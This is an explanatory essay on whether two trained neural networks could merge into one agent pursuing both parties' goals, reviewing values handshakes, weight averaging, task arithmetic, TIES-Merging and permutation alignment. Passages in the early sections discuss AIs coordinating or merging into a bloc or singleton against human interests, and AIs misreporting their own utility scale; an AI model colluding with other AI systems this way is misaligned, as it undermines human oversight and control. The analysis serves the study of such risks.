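# Whether trained neural networks could merge and keep both parties' goals

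## What would it mean for two AIs to merge?

"Merging" AI systems can mean two things. In machine learning, it is a routine technique for computing one new network from the parameters of two or more trained networks, usually by averaging them. In writing about the long-run risks of AI, it is a way for two rival agents to settle a conflict by creating a single agent that pursues a weighted mix of their goals and handing everything over to it. This kind of merger is so far a thought experiment, and whether it could ever be achieved by combining trained networks, through averaging or some other method, is an open question.

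People arguing about AI takeover sometimes confuse the two meanings. Some expect AIs to act as a bloc against humans because they will coordinate well enough to merge into one agent. A sceptic can answer that current AIs cannot merge, and that the ability to coordinate will probably grow by degrees, so people would see power concentrating and could pull back in time. Others reply that engineers merge models all the time by manipulating their weights directly, and that two developers could also merge their models by pooling compute, algorithms and data to train a new one. The sceptic can respond that the original claim was about two agents becoming one that pursues the values of both, and that it is doubtful that averaging weights reliably achieves this.

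The two sides mean different things by "merge", and the sceptic is right to separate them. Today's systems don't merge in the sense that applies to agents, but this is weak evidence about later systems, which may be much better at inspecting and redesigning themselves. The rejoinder's point about training a new model is also fairly close to what the people who first proposed merging had in mind.

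### Some vocabulary

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as text or an image, into an output. Its weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts and that determine what it does. A large language model has billions of them. Developers usually train a general base model first, then make specialised versions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower task or for a reward. A reward is a score that the training process gives to the network's behaviour, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

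All the networks that descend from one base model form a lineage. Two companies that start from different random weights produce two lineages, even if they use the same design and much the same data. Two rival AIs could be fine-tuned versions of one base model, or they could come from different lineages. A method that can merge networks within a lineage may fail on networks from different lineages.

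A utility function, a term from economics and decision theory, assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An ideally rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Developers apply a reward from outside during training, whereas a utility function describes what the agent's own choices aim at. A network rewarded for polite answers might end up favouring politeness, the approval of its raters, or nothing stable enough to call a goal. Here, "goal" means what a system's choices consistently favour, including in situations unlike its training.

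### The third AI

*trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, begins with two corporations that want to cooperate and can either trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation act for themselves and not for its owners. Bigger firms have higher agency costs, which is one reason the economy isn't a single firm.

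Two AIs face the same choice, Dai wrote, but merging should look much better to them. By merging he meant something specific: the two AIs create a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If U_A and U_B are the two utility functions, the third AI maximises

U = s × U_A + (1 − s) × U_B,

where s, a number between 0 and 1, is A's share in the bargain. This U is the joint utility function, and making an agent that maximises it is value merging. (The shares have nothing to do with the weights inside a network, though people often call both "weights".)

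Trading partners have to watch each other for as long as they trade, whereas parties to a merger only have to check once, while the new AI is being built, that it will optimise the agreed function. After that there are no separate interests to police, so there are no "perpetual agency costs". Dai thought that checking a new AI during its construction would be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. He suggested that, if this is right, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything.

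There was a variant for minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. Each member of a group rewrites itself to maximise the same combined function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone has done it. This might stop short of a singleton, since the last two groups would have no third party left to check them.

An example shows why enforcement matters so much to the argument. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 0.9 probability of conquering country B in a war that would cost each of them a trillion dollars. Both would do better to roll a ten-sided die, with A winning on nine of the faces, and abide by the result. But if nothing binds A to a roll it has lost, A will invade anyway, which raises B's chance of being conquered to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B would be foolish to roll. A merger removes this problem because A no longer exists to break the agreement,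 but only if the new agent is what both parties think it is. They therefore have to rely entirely on their inspection of that agent.

In the 2008 argument, Dai pictured an AI whose designers can write a utility function into it. Nobody writes a trained network's goals this way. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights, and there is no line of code that two suspicious parties could read together and approve. Giving the merged AI a utility function that both parties can check is what makes merging easy in Dai's argument, and it is the hardest step for trained networks.

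### Paperclips, thumbtacks and the 60–40 mix

The idea later became known as a values handshake, which the wiki entry *Values handshakes* defines as "a proposed form of trade between superintelligences". The entry takes its example from a blog post by the writer Scott Alexander, in which humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and aliens in Andromeda build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two AIs meet, they could fight, but either might lose, the fighting would burn resources, the winner might be too weak to fend off a third party, and the loser might do something terrible before it was defeated. Since both can predict well, they may also know the odds beforehand, which gives them little reason to fight. If the paperclip AI would win with probability 60%, both can rewrite themselves as an agreed successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

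Alexander's version also improves on splitting the universe in two because a single owner can put each resource to its best use, whether for paperclips or thumbtacks, without trading. The successor also deals with outsiders as a single agent. The post may not be entirely serious. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a wiki page named after the post, notes that Alexander published it on April Fool's Day and so kept some deniability. The handshake doesn't depend on the rest of the post, which is about cooperation across the multiverse.

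A successor that gives two AIs' goals 60–40 weights can end up spending all its resources on one of them. Suppose one AI's utility is the number of paperclips, the other's is the number of thumbtacks, and a tonne of matter makes the same number of either. A successor that maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks makes only paperclips, because every tonne adds more to the total that way. If someone then finds a way to make thumbtacks with half the material, a tonne of thumbtacks adds 0.8 to the total for every 0.6 from a tonne of paperclips, and the successor makes only thumbtacks. A party that thought it had negotiated 40% of the universe therefore gets either nothing or everything, depending on how much material each thumbtack takes.

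The result changes if each AI cares less about each extra object the more it has. With logarithmic utilities, the same shares lead the successor to spend 60% of the matter on paperclips and 40% on thumbtacks, even if thumbtacks become easier to make. With the simple counting utilities, the parties can still get a 60–40 division if they choose units in which a tonne of either object counts the same, set equal shares so that all divisions tie, and add a tie-breaking rule that picks 60–40. All of these outcomes lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which neither party can gain without the other losing. So a weighted sum can produce a sensible compromise, but to predict what it will get, each party needs to know the shape of both utility functions and how easy each object is to make, as well as the shares.

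The weighted sum also depends on the units of each utility function. Multiplying every number in A's utility function by a thousand wouldn't change A's behaviour, because A would still rank its options the same way, but it would greatly change the weighted sum. A weight of "60%" is therefore meaningless until the parties agree on a common scale. They can't determine that scale by watching each other's behaviour, and an AI might have reason to misreport its own scale.

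Differing beliefs also complicate a merger. Dai said that the merged agent should average the parties' prior probabilities along with their utilities. But suppose A is 90% sure that some planet is rich in ore and B is 90% sure that it isn't. Both would prefer a contract that gives the planet to whoever is right over an even split, because each expects to get the whole planet with probability 0.9 rather than half of it for certain. Parties who disagree about facts thus have a reason to bet with their shares. The successor they'd choose to build would therefore have no fixed s, and its goals would drift towards those of whoever predicted better.

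These problems don't rule out the proposal, since clever agents could presumably write a better contract than a bare weighted sum. But "a mix of both parties' goals" is much more exact than it sounds, and only a fairly narrow range of results would qualify as one.

### Why anyone would care

Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). The post's premise is that AIs will probably coordinate with each other more easily, and on a larger scale, than humans can, for example by combining their utility functions to become one coherent agent.

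The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people in a world of far more capable machines would be a bit like retirees choosing a country to live in. In his view, they wouldn't need to share the machines' values as long as the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replied that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans can't count on those laws to protect them.

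Merging also matters for the design of safe AI. A corrigible AI lets humans shut it down or change how it works. It seems such an AI couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that answers to different humans. If merging is a big advantage, a safety method that rules it out puts safe AIs at a disadvantage, however capable they are otherwise.

The premise is open to doubt. A program that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break a promise and vanish more easily than a human, whose body makes it hard to hide from a court. AIs could also differ far more than people do in what they want and how they think, which might make it harder for them to predict each other. Even if agreements were easy to enforce, the AIs would still have to settle how to divide the gains, which is what many human quarrels are about. On the other hand, designers can search a much wider range of minds than evolution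 did, and they have a competitive reason to look for ones that cooperate well. I find it hard to see how to resolve this in general, but part of it can be answered empirically by looking at what happens when someone tries to merge two trained networks.

### Four operations under one name

People use "merging" for at least four different things one could do with two trained networks.

The simplest method is weight merging. It combines two networks, A and B, that have the same design, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Each weight in the new network is a × (its value in A) + (1 − a) × (its value in B). A 2025 tutorial at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, presented this as the core approach, and one slide acknowledged the likely reaction with the words, "Averaging weights? That doesn't sound right." A small example shows why the doubt is reasonable. A network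 that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged whether both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging those two networks makes both weights 0, so the merged network returns 0 for every input. Real merges often work far better than this, for reasons related to the networks' lineage.

Even when weight merging works, the engineer chooses a, which sets how the networks' weights are mixed, whereas the parties to a values handshake care about s, which sets how their utilities are mixed. A network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so setting a to 0.6 doesn't guarantee that the result favours A's goal at 60%, on any scale.

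A second operation would combine the two networks' goals and leave most of both networks alone. It would extract the part of each network that scores outcomes, then build an agent that optimises a weighted average of the two scores. This matches the joint utility function most closely, but it requires each network to have a separable part that scores outcomes, and whether they do is disputed.

One can also keep both networks and run them together. The familiar form is an ensemble, in which several models process the same input and the system averages their predictions. Wolfe explains in *Model Merging* that machine learning has used ensembles for decades, but they require computing every model's output, and researchers turned to averaging weights partly to avoid this. They therefore developed weight merging to improve performance with less computation than an ensemble, not to reconcile conflicting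 goals. An ensemble leaves both parties intact, but averaging two agents' actions is different from averaging their goals. For example, if two navigators are making for different ports, a ship that follows the average of their headings may reach neither.

Finally, the parties can pool their compute, data and methods to train a successor to serve both goals. The successor can be a new network or an old one trained further. Dai's third AI is an example. His proposal doesn't require the new AI to contain any piece of the old ones, but both parties must be able to tell what it will pursue, and training makes that difficult in its own way.

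### Three tests

The result of any of these operations counts as a value merger only if it is competent and pursues both goals in a proportion that the parties know in advance.

Engineers usually measure a merged network's competence. For example, in an article for Oxford Mathematics, Evans (2026) compared several merging methods by their mean-squared error on a common validation set, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Evans also offered a diagnostic for predicting when a merge is likely to achieve low error. Competence matters because a merged agent that can't plan or recognise objects won't pursue anybody's goals. But error on digits doesn't measure whether a merge preserves goals, because a digit classifier has no conflicting goals to reconcile.

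Testing whether a merged network has kept both goals is harder than testing whether it has kept both skills, partly because goals compete in a way that skills needn't. A network can be good at both chemistry and law, but it can't turn the same tonne of matter into both paperclips and thumbtacks. Evidence that it has kept two skills therefore doesn't show that it would compromise when two goals conflict. Testing for that requires situations where serving A sets B back, including situations unlike anything in training. The network might favour A throughout, or it might favour A in some settings and B in others, with no consistent trade-off between them. In the second case, no single joint utility function would describe it.

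The parties have to know the proportion beforehand because they can't undo the deal. Once they have handed over their assets, a party that gets a tenth of what it expected has no means left to contest the result. How precisely they need to know the proportion depends on how bad the alternative is. In the earlier example of the 60–40 war with simple counting utilities, if fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize, A can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the original total from war, and B can expect 0.36. Merging is then better than fighting for both only if A's expected share is between 0.54 and 0.64. Some randomness in the share is tolerable if both sides agree on the average and don't mind risk. But an error of more than a few points in the average, or a suspicion that the other side understands the merging procedure better, is enough to make one of them prefer war.

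## Why can two fine-tuned versions of one model be averaged?

Averaging weights is harmless in a simple enough model. Suppose a model only multiplies its input by one weight, which is 2 in one version and 4 in another. A merged version with the average weight, 3, always gives the average of the two outputs, so it matches an ensemble of both versions but requires running only one model.

Deep networks lack this property. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so weights in different layers multiply each other. Networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Averaging two good sets of weights can therefore produce a bad one. In the earlier two-weight network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both work, but their average, (0, 0), returns 0.

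A variation on that example suggests why averaging can still work within a lineage. Suppose the base model's weights are (1, 1), and two teams fine-tune it to multiply its input by 1.2. One team gets (1.2, 1) and the other gets (1, 1.2). The average, (1.1, 1.1), multiplies the input by 1.21, which is almost right even though the teams changed different weights. With changes this small, 1.1 × 1.1 is close to 1 + 0.1 + 0.1, so the effects of changing each weight nearly add.

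### The loss barrier

A network's loss measures its error on a task, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. If each set of weights is a point on a landscape and the loss is the height there, training moves the network downhill. Averaging the weights of two trained networks gives the point halfway between them, which may lie in the same valley or on a ridge.

If A and B are the weights of the two networks, L is the loss, and λ runs from 0 to 1, the loss barrier is

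[maximum over λ of L(λA + (1 − λ)B)] − ½ × [L(A) + L(B)].

The barrier between two networks is the highest loss anywhere on the line between them, minus the average loss of the two ends. If the loss is the squared error on an input of 1, the networks (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each have a loss of 0 and their midpoint has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. The barrier between the two fine-tuned versions, (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.2), is only 0.0001. Researchers say two networks have linear mode connectivity when there is almost no barrier between them. A "mode" is a low point in the loss that training has found.

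The definition suits two networks that are about equally good at the same task, and Crisostomi (2026) presents it for that case in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging: Foundations and Algorithms*. It is less suitable for specialists. Suppose a law model has a loss of 0.1 on a law exam, a chemistry model has a loss of 0.5, and the loss climbs steadily along the line between them. The loss never rises above the chemistry model's, yet the formula gives a barrier of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) subtract the loss of the worse end instead, which gives 0 here. Under either definition, the barrier can't be negative because the ends are on the line. It can therefore be used to detect damage from merging, but not to show that a merged network is better than both its parents.

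### How much training do two copies need to share?

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently found curved paths between separately trained networks along which the loss stays low. Researchers had previously thought that such networks sat in isolated valleys. Crisostomi recounts that the paths Draxler's group found were essentially flat, and that Garipov's group could approximate theirs with two straight segments. But finding such a path takes further training, and a plain average of two networks lies on the straight line between them, where the loss may still be high.

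In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when error also stays low along the straight line between two trained networks. For each of several networks, they made two copies with the same random starting weights and trained both on the same images, varying only the order of the images and the random alterations made to them. They then measured the error of 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two trained copies, and counted the copies as connected if the error rose less than two percentage points above the copies' average. Only the smallest network, which classified handwritten digits, met this standard. For all the larger ones, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies had started from identical weights.

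The outcome changed when Frankle and colleagues trained each network for a while before copying it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one network needed 1.5% of its training before its copies stayed connected, and another needed 3%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, two bigger networks needed 16% and 20%. Copying a network later also gives the copies less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result. So they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, giving the copies a full-length training run whenever they were split, and found no real difference. Starting from the same random weights isn't enough to determine which region a network will end up in, but early training seems to settle it.

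Fine-tuned versions of one base model share all of that model's training, which is usually far more than 20% of their total training. But they can differ in much more than the order of their data, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about them.

Shared training probably helps partly because it leaves the networks close together. Song and Zheng give a limit on how much averaging can cost:

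L(½A + ½B) − ½ × [L(A) + L(B)] ≤ (K ÷ 8) × (distance between A and B)²,

where K is a ceiling on how sharply the loss landscape curves. Halving the distance between the networks cuts the worst case to a quarter. The limit has to allow for the sharpest curve in the landscape, so the true cost may be much lower.

Shared training also keeps the neurons in matching roles. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its behaviour, so separate training runs can put the same feature in different places, whereas fine-tuning mostly leaves features where the base model had them. Song and Zheng consider a shared base the most important condition for linear connectivity between language models. They also cite work by Lubana and colleagues, who found that networks joined by a straight low-loss line tend to compute their answers in similar ways, and that networks relying on quite different features can't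 be joined this way. If that holds generally, weight merging works best on two AIs that already compute their answers similarly.

### Model soups

Developers often fine-tune a base model many times on one task, with different training settings, and keep only the best version. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the versions instead. They built on a 2020 finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that the average of two models fine-tuned from the same base is at least as accurate as the two models.

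The researchers' main experiment used 72 versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, all fine-tuned on ImageNet. The best single version classified 80.38% of the test images correctly, and the average of all 72 classified 79.97% correctly. To make a "greedy soup", the researchers ranked the versions by their accuracy on images held back from training, added them to the average one at a time, and kept each only if the held-back accuracy didn't fall. The resulting average of five versions scored 81.03%. The gain was larger on five further test sets with unusual images, such as sketches, where the greedy soup averaged 50.75% and the best single version 47.83%. With a much bigger model, a soup of 14 versions out of 58 reached 90.94% on ImageNet. This was a record at the time, but only 0.22 points above the version a developer would otherwise have picked.

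The selection step matters because some versions had a barrier between them. Most of these had been fine-tuned with a high learning rate, which changes the weights in large steps. Averaging is likely to work when two versions share a base, but it can still fail if training moves them too far apart.

Wortsman and colleagues also worked out when a soup of two models should match an ensemble of the same two. Their approximation has the form

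loss of soup − loss of ensemble ≈ ½ × λ(1 − λ) × (D − C).

C is how strongly the soup's loss curves upwards along the line between the models. D measures how differently the two models score the possible answers, mainly where the soup is unsure of the answer. A bowl-shaped loss therefore favours the soup, and disagreement between the models favours the ensemble. The formula predicted the measured differences well except at the highest learning rate, where it wasn't expected to hold. Ensembling also made the models' confidence a better guide to how often they were right, which souping did not.

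The models in each of these soups were all fine-tuned for the same task, so their goals didn't conflict. The evidence that averaging can combine different abilities comes from other research.

### Adding and subtracting skills

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated fine-tuning as a change that one can store, scale and reuse. They subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and called the result a task vector. For a model A,

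task vector of A = A − base.

An engineer can multiply this vector by a number m and add it back to the base. With m = 1 the result is A itself, a smaller m applies the change in part, and a negative m pushes the base the other way. Averaging turns out to be a special case, since

½A + ½B = base + ½ × (task vector of A) + ½ × (task vector of B).

So an average keeps half of each model's changes. Adding the vectors with m = 1 keeps both changes in full.

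To test addition, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including recognising cars, traffic signs and satellite photographs. When they added the task vectors of two models, the resulting model kept on average 98.9% of the two specialists' accuracy on their own tasks. When they added all eight vectors, the best single model kept 91.2% of the specialists' accuracy across the eight tasks.

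Task vectors can also be subtracted. Subtracting one from a large CLIP model cut its average accuracy on the targeted task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. In a test closer to character than to skill, researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which made 57% of its outputs toxic. Subtracting that task vector from the original model reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size.

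Task vectors can also be combined by analogy. In one experiment, researchers wanted a model that could judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews without using any labelled Yelp reviews. They took the vector for judging Amazon reviews, added the vector for predicting Yelp text and subtracted the one for predicting Amazon text. For the smallest model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. For the largest, the gain was only 0.1 points.

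In each case the researchers chose m by testing different values on examples held back from training, which was possible because the tasks had right answers. Two parties merging their goals would need an equivalent test to choose m.

### When do the changes add cleanly?

In the two-weight network, the effects of two changes nearly add up when the changes are small, but not when they are large. Suppose the weights start at (1, 1), and one party adds 0.2 to the first while the other adds 0.2 to the second. Each change alone raises the output for an input of 1 from 1 to 1.2. Adding the two effects predicts 1.4, which is close to the true result of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If each party adds 2 instead, each change alone raises the output to 3, so addition predicts 5, but the combined network gives 3 × 3 = 9.

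Task vectors therefore add cleanly if the network is nearly linear in its weights around the base model, so that

output of merged model ≈ output of base + effect of A's change + effect of B's change.

Even then, A keeps its skill only if B's change has little effect on the inputs that A's task uses. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were usually nearly at right angles to each other, and speculated that this is why adding them causes so little interference. Related tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, overlapped more. But right angles can't be the whole explanation, because the changes (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the example above are at right angles and still interact strongly.

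Near-linearity is also only part of the explanation. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) replaced fine-tuned CLIP models with their linear approximations around the base model. When task vectors were added, the approximations were clearly less accurate than the real models, but they should have done as well if linear behaviour were all that mattered. They kept a larger fraction of their own single-task accuracy after merging, though, and were better at forgetting a task when its vector was subtracted. So linear behaviour seems to make task vectors easier to combine, but real networks also benefit from some nonlinear behaviour that this theory leaves out.

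Crisostomi offers a different account, which links merging to ordinary training. Suppose fine-tuning consists of a single training step that uses all of a task's data. The step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the task's loss fastest, so A's task vector is −η × (slope of L_A at the base), where η is the learning rate and L_A is A's loss. B's is −η × (slope of L_B at the base). If one mixes the two vectors in the proportions s and 1 − s, the result is

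−η × slope of [s × L_A + (1 − s) × L_B],

which is exactly the step that training on the weighted sum of the two losses would have taken.

This looks a lot like Dai's joint utility function with losses in place of utilities, and it gives the mixing proportions a clear meaning. But merging matches joint training exactly only for that first step. After that, A and B each follow the slope of their own loss at their own position, whereas joint training would measure both slopes at one shared position. Crisostomi shows that the resulting error depends on how curved the losses are and grows with the square of the learning rate, which fits the trouble high learning rates caused in model soups. Long or aggressive fine-tuning therefore makes merging a worse substitute for joint training. A loss measures error on a task, so even if merging matched joint training perfectly, we still wouldn't know what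 happens when two networks have been trained on different rewards.

### Interference and TIES-Merging

If one task vector raises a weight and another lowers it, adding them cancels part of both changes. Several later methods try to reduce this interference. The best known is probably *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), which deals with two problems: many of the changes made by fine-tuning are small and mostly noise, and some of the larger ones point in opposite directions.

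According to *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024), the procedure first trims each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and "elects" the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, multiplies the result by a scaling factor and adds it to the base model.

Suppose three models change one weight by +0.6, −0.2 and +0.01. A plain average is about +0.14. TIES-Merging trims the +0.01, chooses the positive sign because 0.6 is larger than 0.2, and drops the −0.2. This leaves the first model's change at its full +0.6 before scaling.

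Yadav, Tam and colleagues found that this improved merged models across a range of tasks. When two networks change a weight in opposite directions, the method keeps the larger change and discards the smaller one. This is an odd way to settle a conflict between two parties, because the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it matters to either party's goal. A party could also get its way more often by multiplying its whole task vector by ten before handing it over. A weighted sum of utility functions has a similar problem with units, but there the parties can at least see that they need to agree on a scale.

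### Merging today's language models

Merging is now common, and Song and Zheng describe it as a mainstream part of developing language models. Crisostomi writes that companies often average several fine-tuned versions to get their best model, and that about 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by the company Hugging Face, came from merging. Researchers have also merged successive snapshots from one model's initial training, sometimes instead of gradually lowering the learning rate.

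*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) cites Cohere's report on its model Command A as evidence that a merged model can keep much of the performance of the specialist models it combines, without surpassing it. The paper also notes that the developers of the Granite embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, merged models trained for different objectives and used the result as a teacher for another model.

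Developers who plan a merge can choose versions that suit each other. Hitit and colleagues studied merges made without this selection. They took four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, and collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. Some versions specialised in finance, medicine, mathematics or a particular language, and others had been stripped of their safety refusals. The researchers merged random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 versions, using 15 groups of each size, and also merged all 12. They then tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks.

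The experiments covered Task Arithmetic, TIES-Merging and four newer methods. Model Stock moves the base towards the average of the fine-tuned versions, but less far when those versions have changed in different directions. The other three split each layer's changes into their main directions. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions and removes overlap between models. Iso-C gives all directions equal strength, and Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak ones after another method has merged the models. The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with the base model, in percentage points.

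| Method | 2 versions | 6 versions | 12 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES-Merging | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task Arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES-Merging with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Task Arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, was the only one that reliably gave appreciable gains. When it merged six or more versions, the result always beat the base model. TIES-Merging stayed close to the base, partly because the researchers, after testing different settings, had kept only the largest 10% of changes and used a scaling factor of 0.1. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the base than the other methods, and lost more accuracy as they merged more versions. We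 would expect this if merging works only near the base model.

The gains are modest, but only a quarter of the individual versions beat their own base model, and the average version was 1.11 points worse. Merging a dozen of them therefore produced a model better than most of the versions that went into it. Hitit and colleagues also report that for three of the four base models, Task Arithmetic beat the best individual version once it combined at least four. I'd put less weight on this than on the comparison with the base models, because their table has 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B versions beating the one listed as best, which can't be right.

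The first column matters most for two parties. Merges of two random versions with Task Arithmetic beat the base model 49% of the time, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Steady gains came only with larger groups, perhaps because the versions' quirks cancel out. Canceling them out wouldn't help two rivals, who may want to keep those quirks.

Hitit and colleagues also merged versions with clearly separate roles, some trained on mathematics and some on medicine. The joint model did almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's specialists alone. They concluded that the trouble with the random groups came from mixing versions whose changes conflict or whose roles aren't clearly separate. Rival goals compete for the same resources, so merging them is likely to be more like merging the random groups.

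## Can networks from separate training runs be put into one set of weights?

Separately trained networks lack the common neuron order that models fine-tuned from the same base inherit from it, and this alone can ruin an average of their weights. A two-neuron network is enough to show how.

The function relu(z) returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A computes relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals the absolute value |x|. One neuron responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. The input weights are (1, −1) in A and (−1, 1) in B, and the output weights are all 1. Averaging the two networks gives input weights of (0, 0), so the merged network returns 0 for every x. Other mixtures also shrink the output. If B's share is λ, the merged network computes |1 − 2λ| × |x|, which falls to 0 at λ = 1/2 and rises back to |x|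 at λ = 1.

If an engineer swaps B's two neurons before averaging, B's input weights become (1, −1), the same as A's, and every mixture of the two networks computes |x| exactly. The swap doesn't change B's output, because B still adds the same two terms. A change to the weights that leaves a network's behaviour the same is called a symmetry. In a deeper network, the engineer also has to rearrange the next layer's weights so that each one still multiplies the same neuron's output.

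The two rivals' goals are at risk only when the networks are averaged, not when they are aligned. Alignment just reorders the parts of B's network, which B's owner can confirm by algebra, so the network keeps whatever goals it had.

### The single-valley conjecture

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the loss barriers between separately trained networks come mostly from differences in how their units are ordered. They proposed that most networks found for a task by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two.

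Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change what it computes, so two networks could do exactly the same thing and still have weights that look unrelated. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of orderings at 10^3498 for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons, and at 10^55109 for ResNet50, a common image classifier. That is certainly enough to hide a valley of low loss between two separately trained networks.

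The original evidence was indirect. Entezari and colleagues compared the barriers between separately trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network, and a statistical test found no difference. But as Ainsworth and colleagues point out, the barriers could look alike even if the separately trained networks had differences that no reordering would remove. To settle the question, someone had to find orderings that removed the barriers.

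### Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways to match neurons between two networks. The first runs both networks on the same data and pairs neurons that respond to the same inputs. The second, weight matching, needs no data and pairs neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are similar. The third starts from the weight-matching result and uses training to adjust the pairing so that the merged network has a lower loss, which is much slower.

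Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is intractable in general, because the right order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. Weight matching therefore reorders one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. For each layer it solves an assignment problem, pairing each unit in one network with a different unit in the other so that their weights match as closely as possible overall. It cycles through the layers until nothing improves, which took 33 seconds for ResNet50. Repeating the passes was essential. When the researchers merged two ResNet50s trained on ImageNet, accuracy was about 7% after a single pass and 51.01% after running the method to the end.

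All three methods removed the barrier between simple networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, weight matching also removed the barrier between two ResNets. Ainsworth and colleagues believed nobody had done this before. On ImageNet, weight matching removed only 67% of the barrier.

The successful ResNets were much wider than usual, with many more neurons in each layer. At the standard width a barrier remained, and it fell as the researchers widened the networks. Width probably helps because two narrow networks can divide the same work among their neurons differently, so that a neuron in A has no good counterpart in B, whereas a very wide network has neurons of nearly every useful kind. Song and Zheng cite a proof by Ferbach and colleagues that sufficiently wide two-layer networks are linearly connected with high probability, but the proof doesn't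 cover deep networks of ordinary width.

Matching also failed early in training and became possible only gradually. It failed with some badly chosen learning rates, and with ConvNeXt, an image-recognition design that has few neurons that can be reordered. None of these failures refutes the conjecture, because a good ordering may exist among the 10^55109 possibilities even if the method didn't find it.

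Some pairs of networks, though, provably can't be aligned by reordering neurons. Ainsworth and colleagues built two by hand, each with two layers of two neurons, to recognise points in the upper left quarter of a square. One checks whether the point is in the upper half and then whether it is in the left half, and the other makes the same checks in the opposite order. Both classify every point correctly, but they can't be averaged successfully under any of the four possible orderings, because reordering neurons within a layer can't move a check to a different layer. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only networks that ordinary training finds, and ordinary training seems to avoid such pairs. Nobody knows exactly why, so it's hard to say whether two developers with different training methods could count on avoiding them.

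One experiment came closer to the case of two parties with different interests. The researchers split CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, so that network A was trained on 20% of the examples from the first 50 categories and 80% of those from the other 50, and network B was trained on the remaining examples. After weight matching, the merged network had a lower loss on the combined test set than either A or B, but not a higher accuracy. It therefore combined some of what each had learned, but it did worse than an ensemble of the two and worse than a single network trained on all the data.

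### Three or more networks

The conjecture implies that a single reordering of a network can align it with all the others at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes this strong form from a weak form, in which each pair of networks has its own reordering. The paper argues that existing evidence supports only the weak form. It also reports that barriers among three networks fall as the networks get wider, which suggests that the strong form may hold under some conditions.

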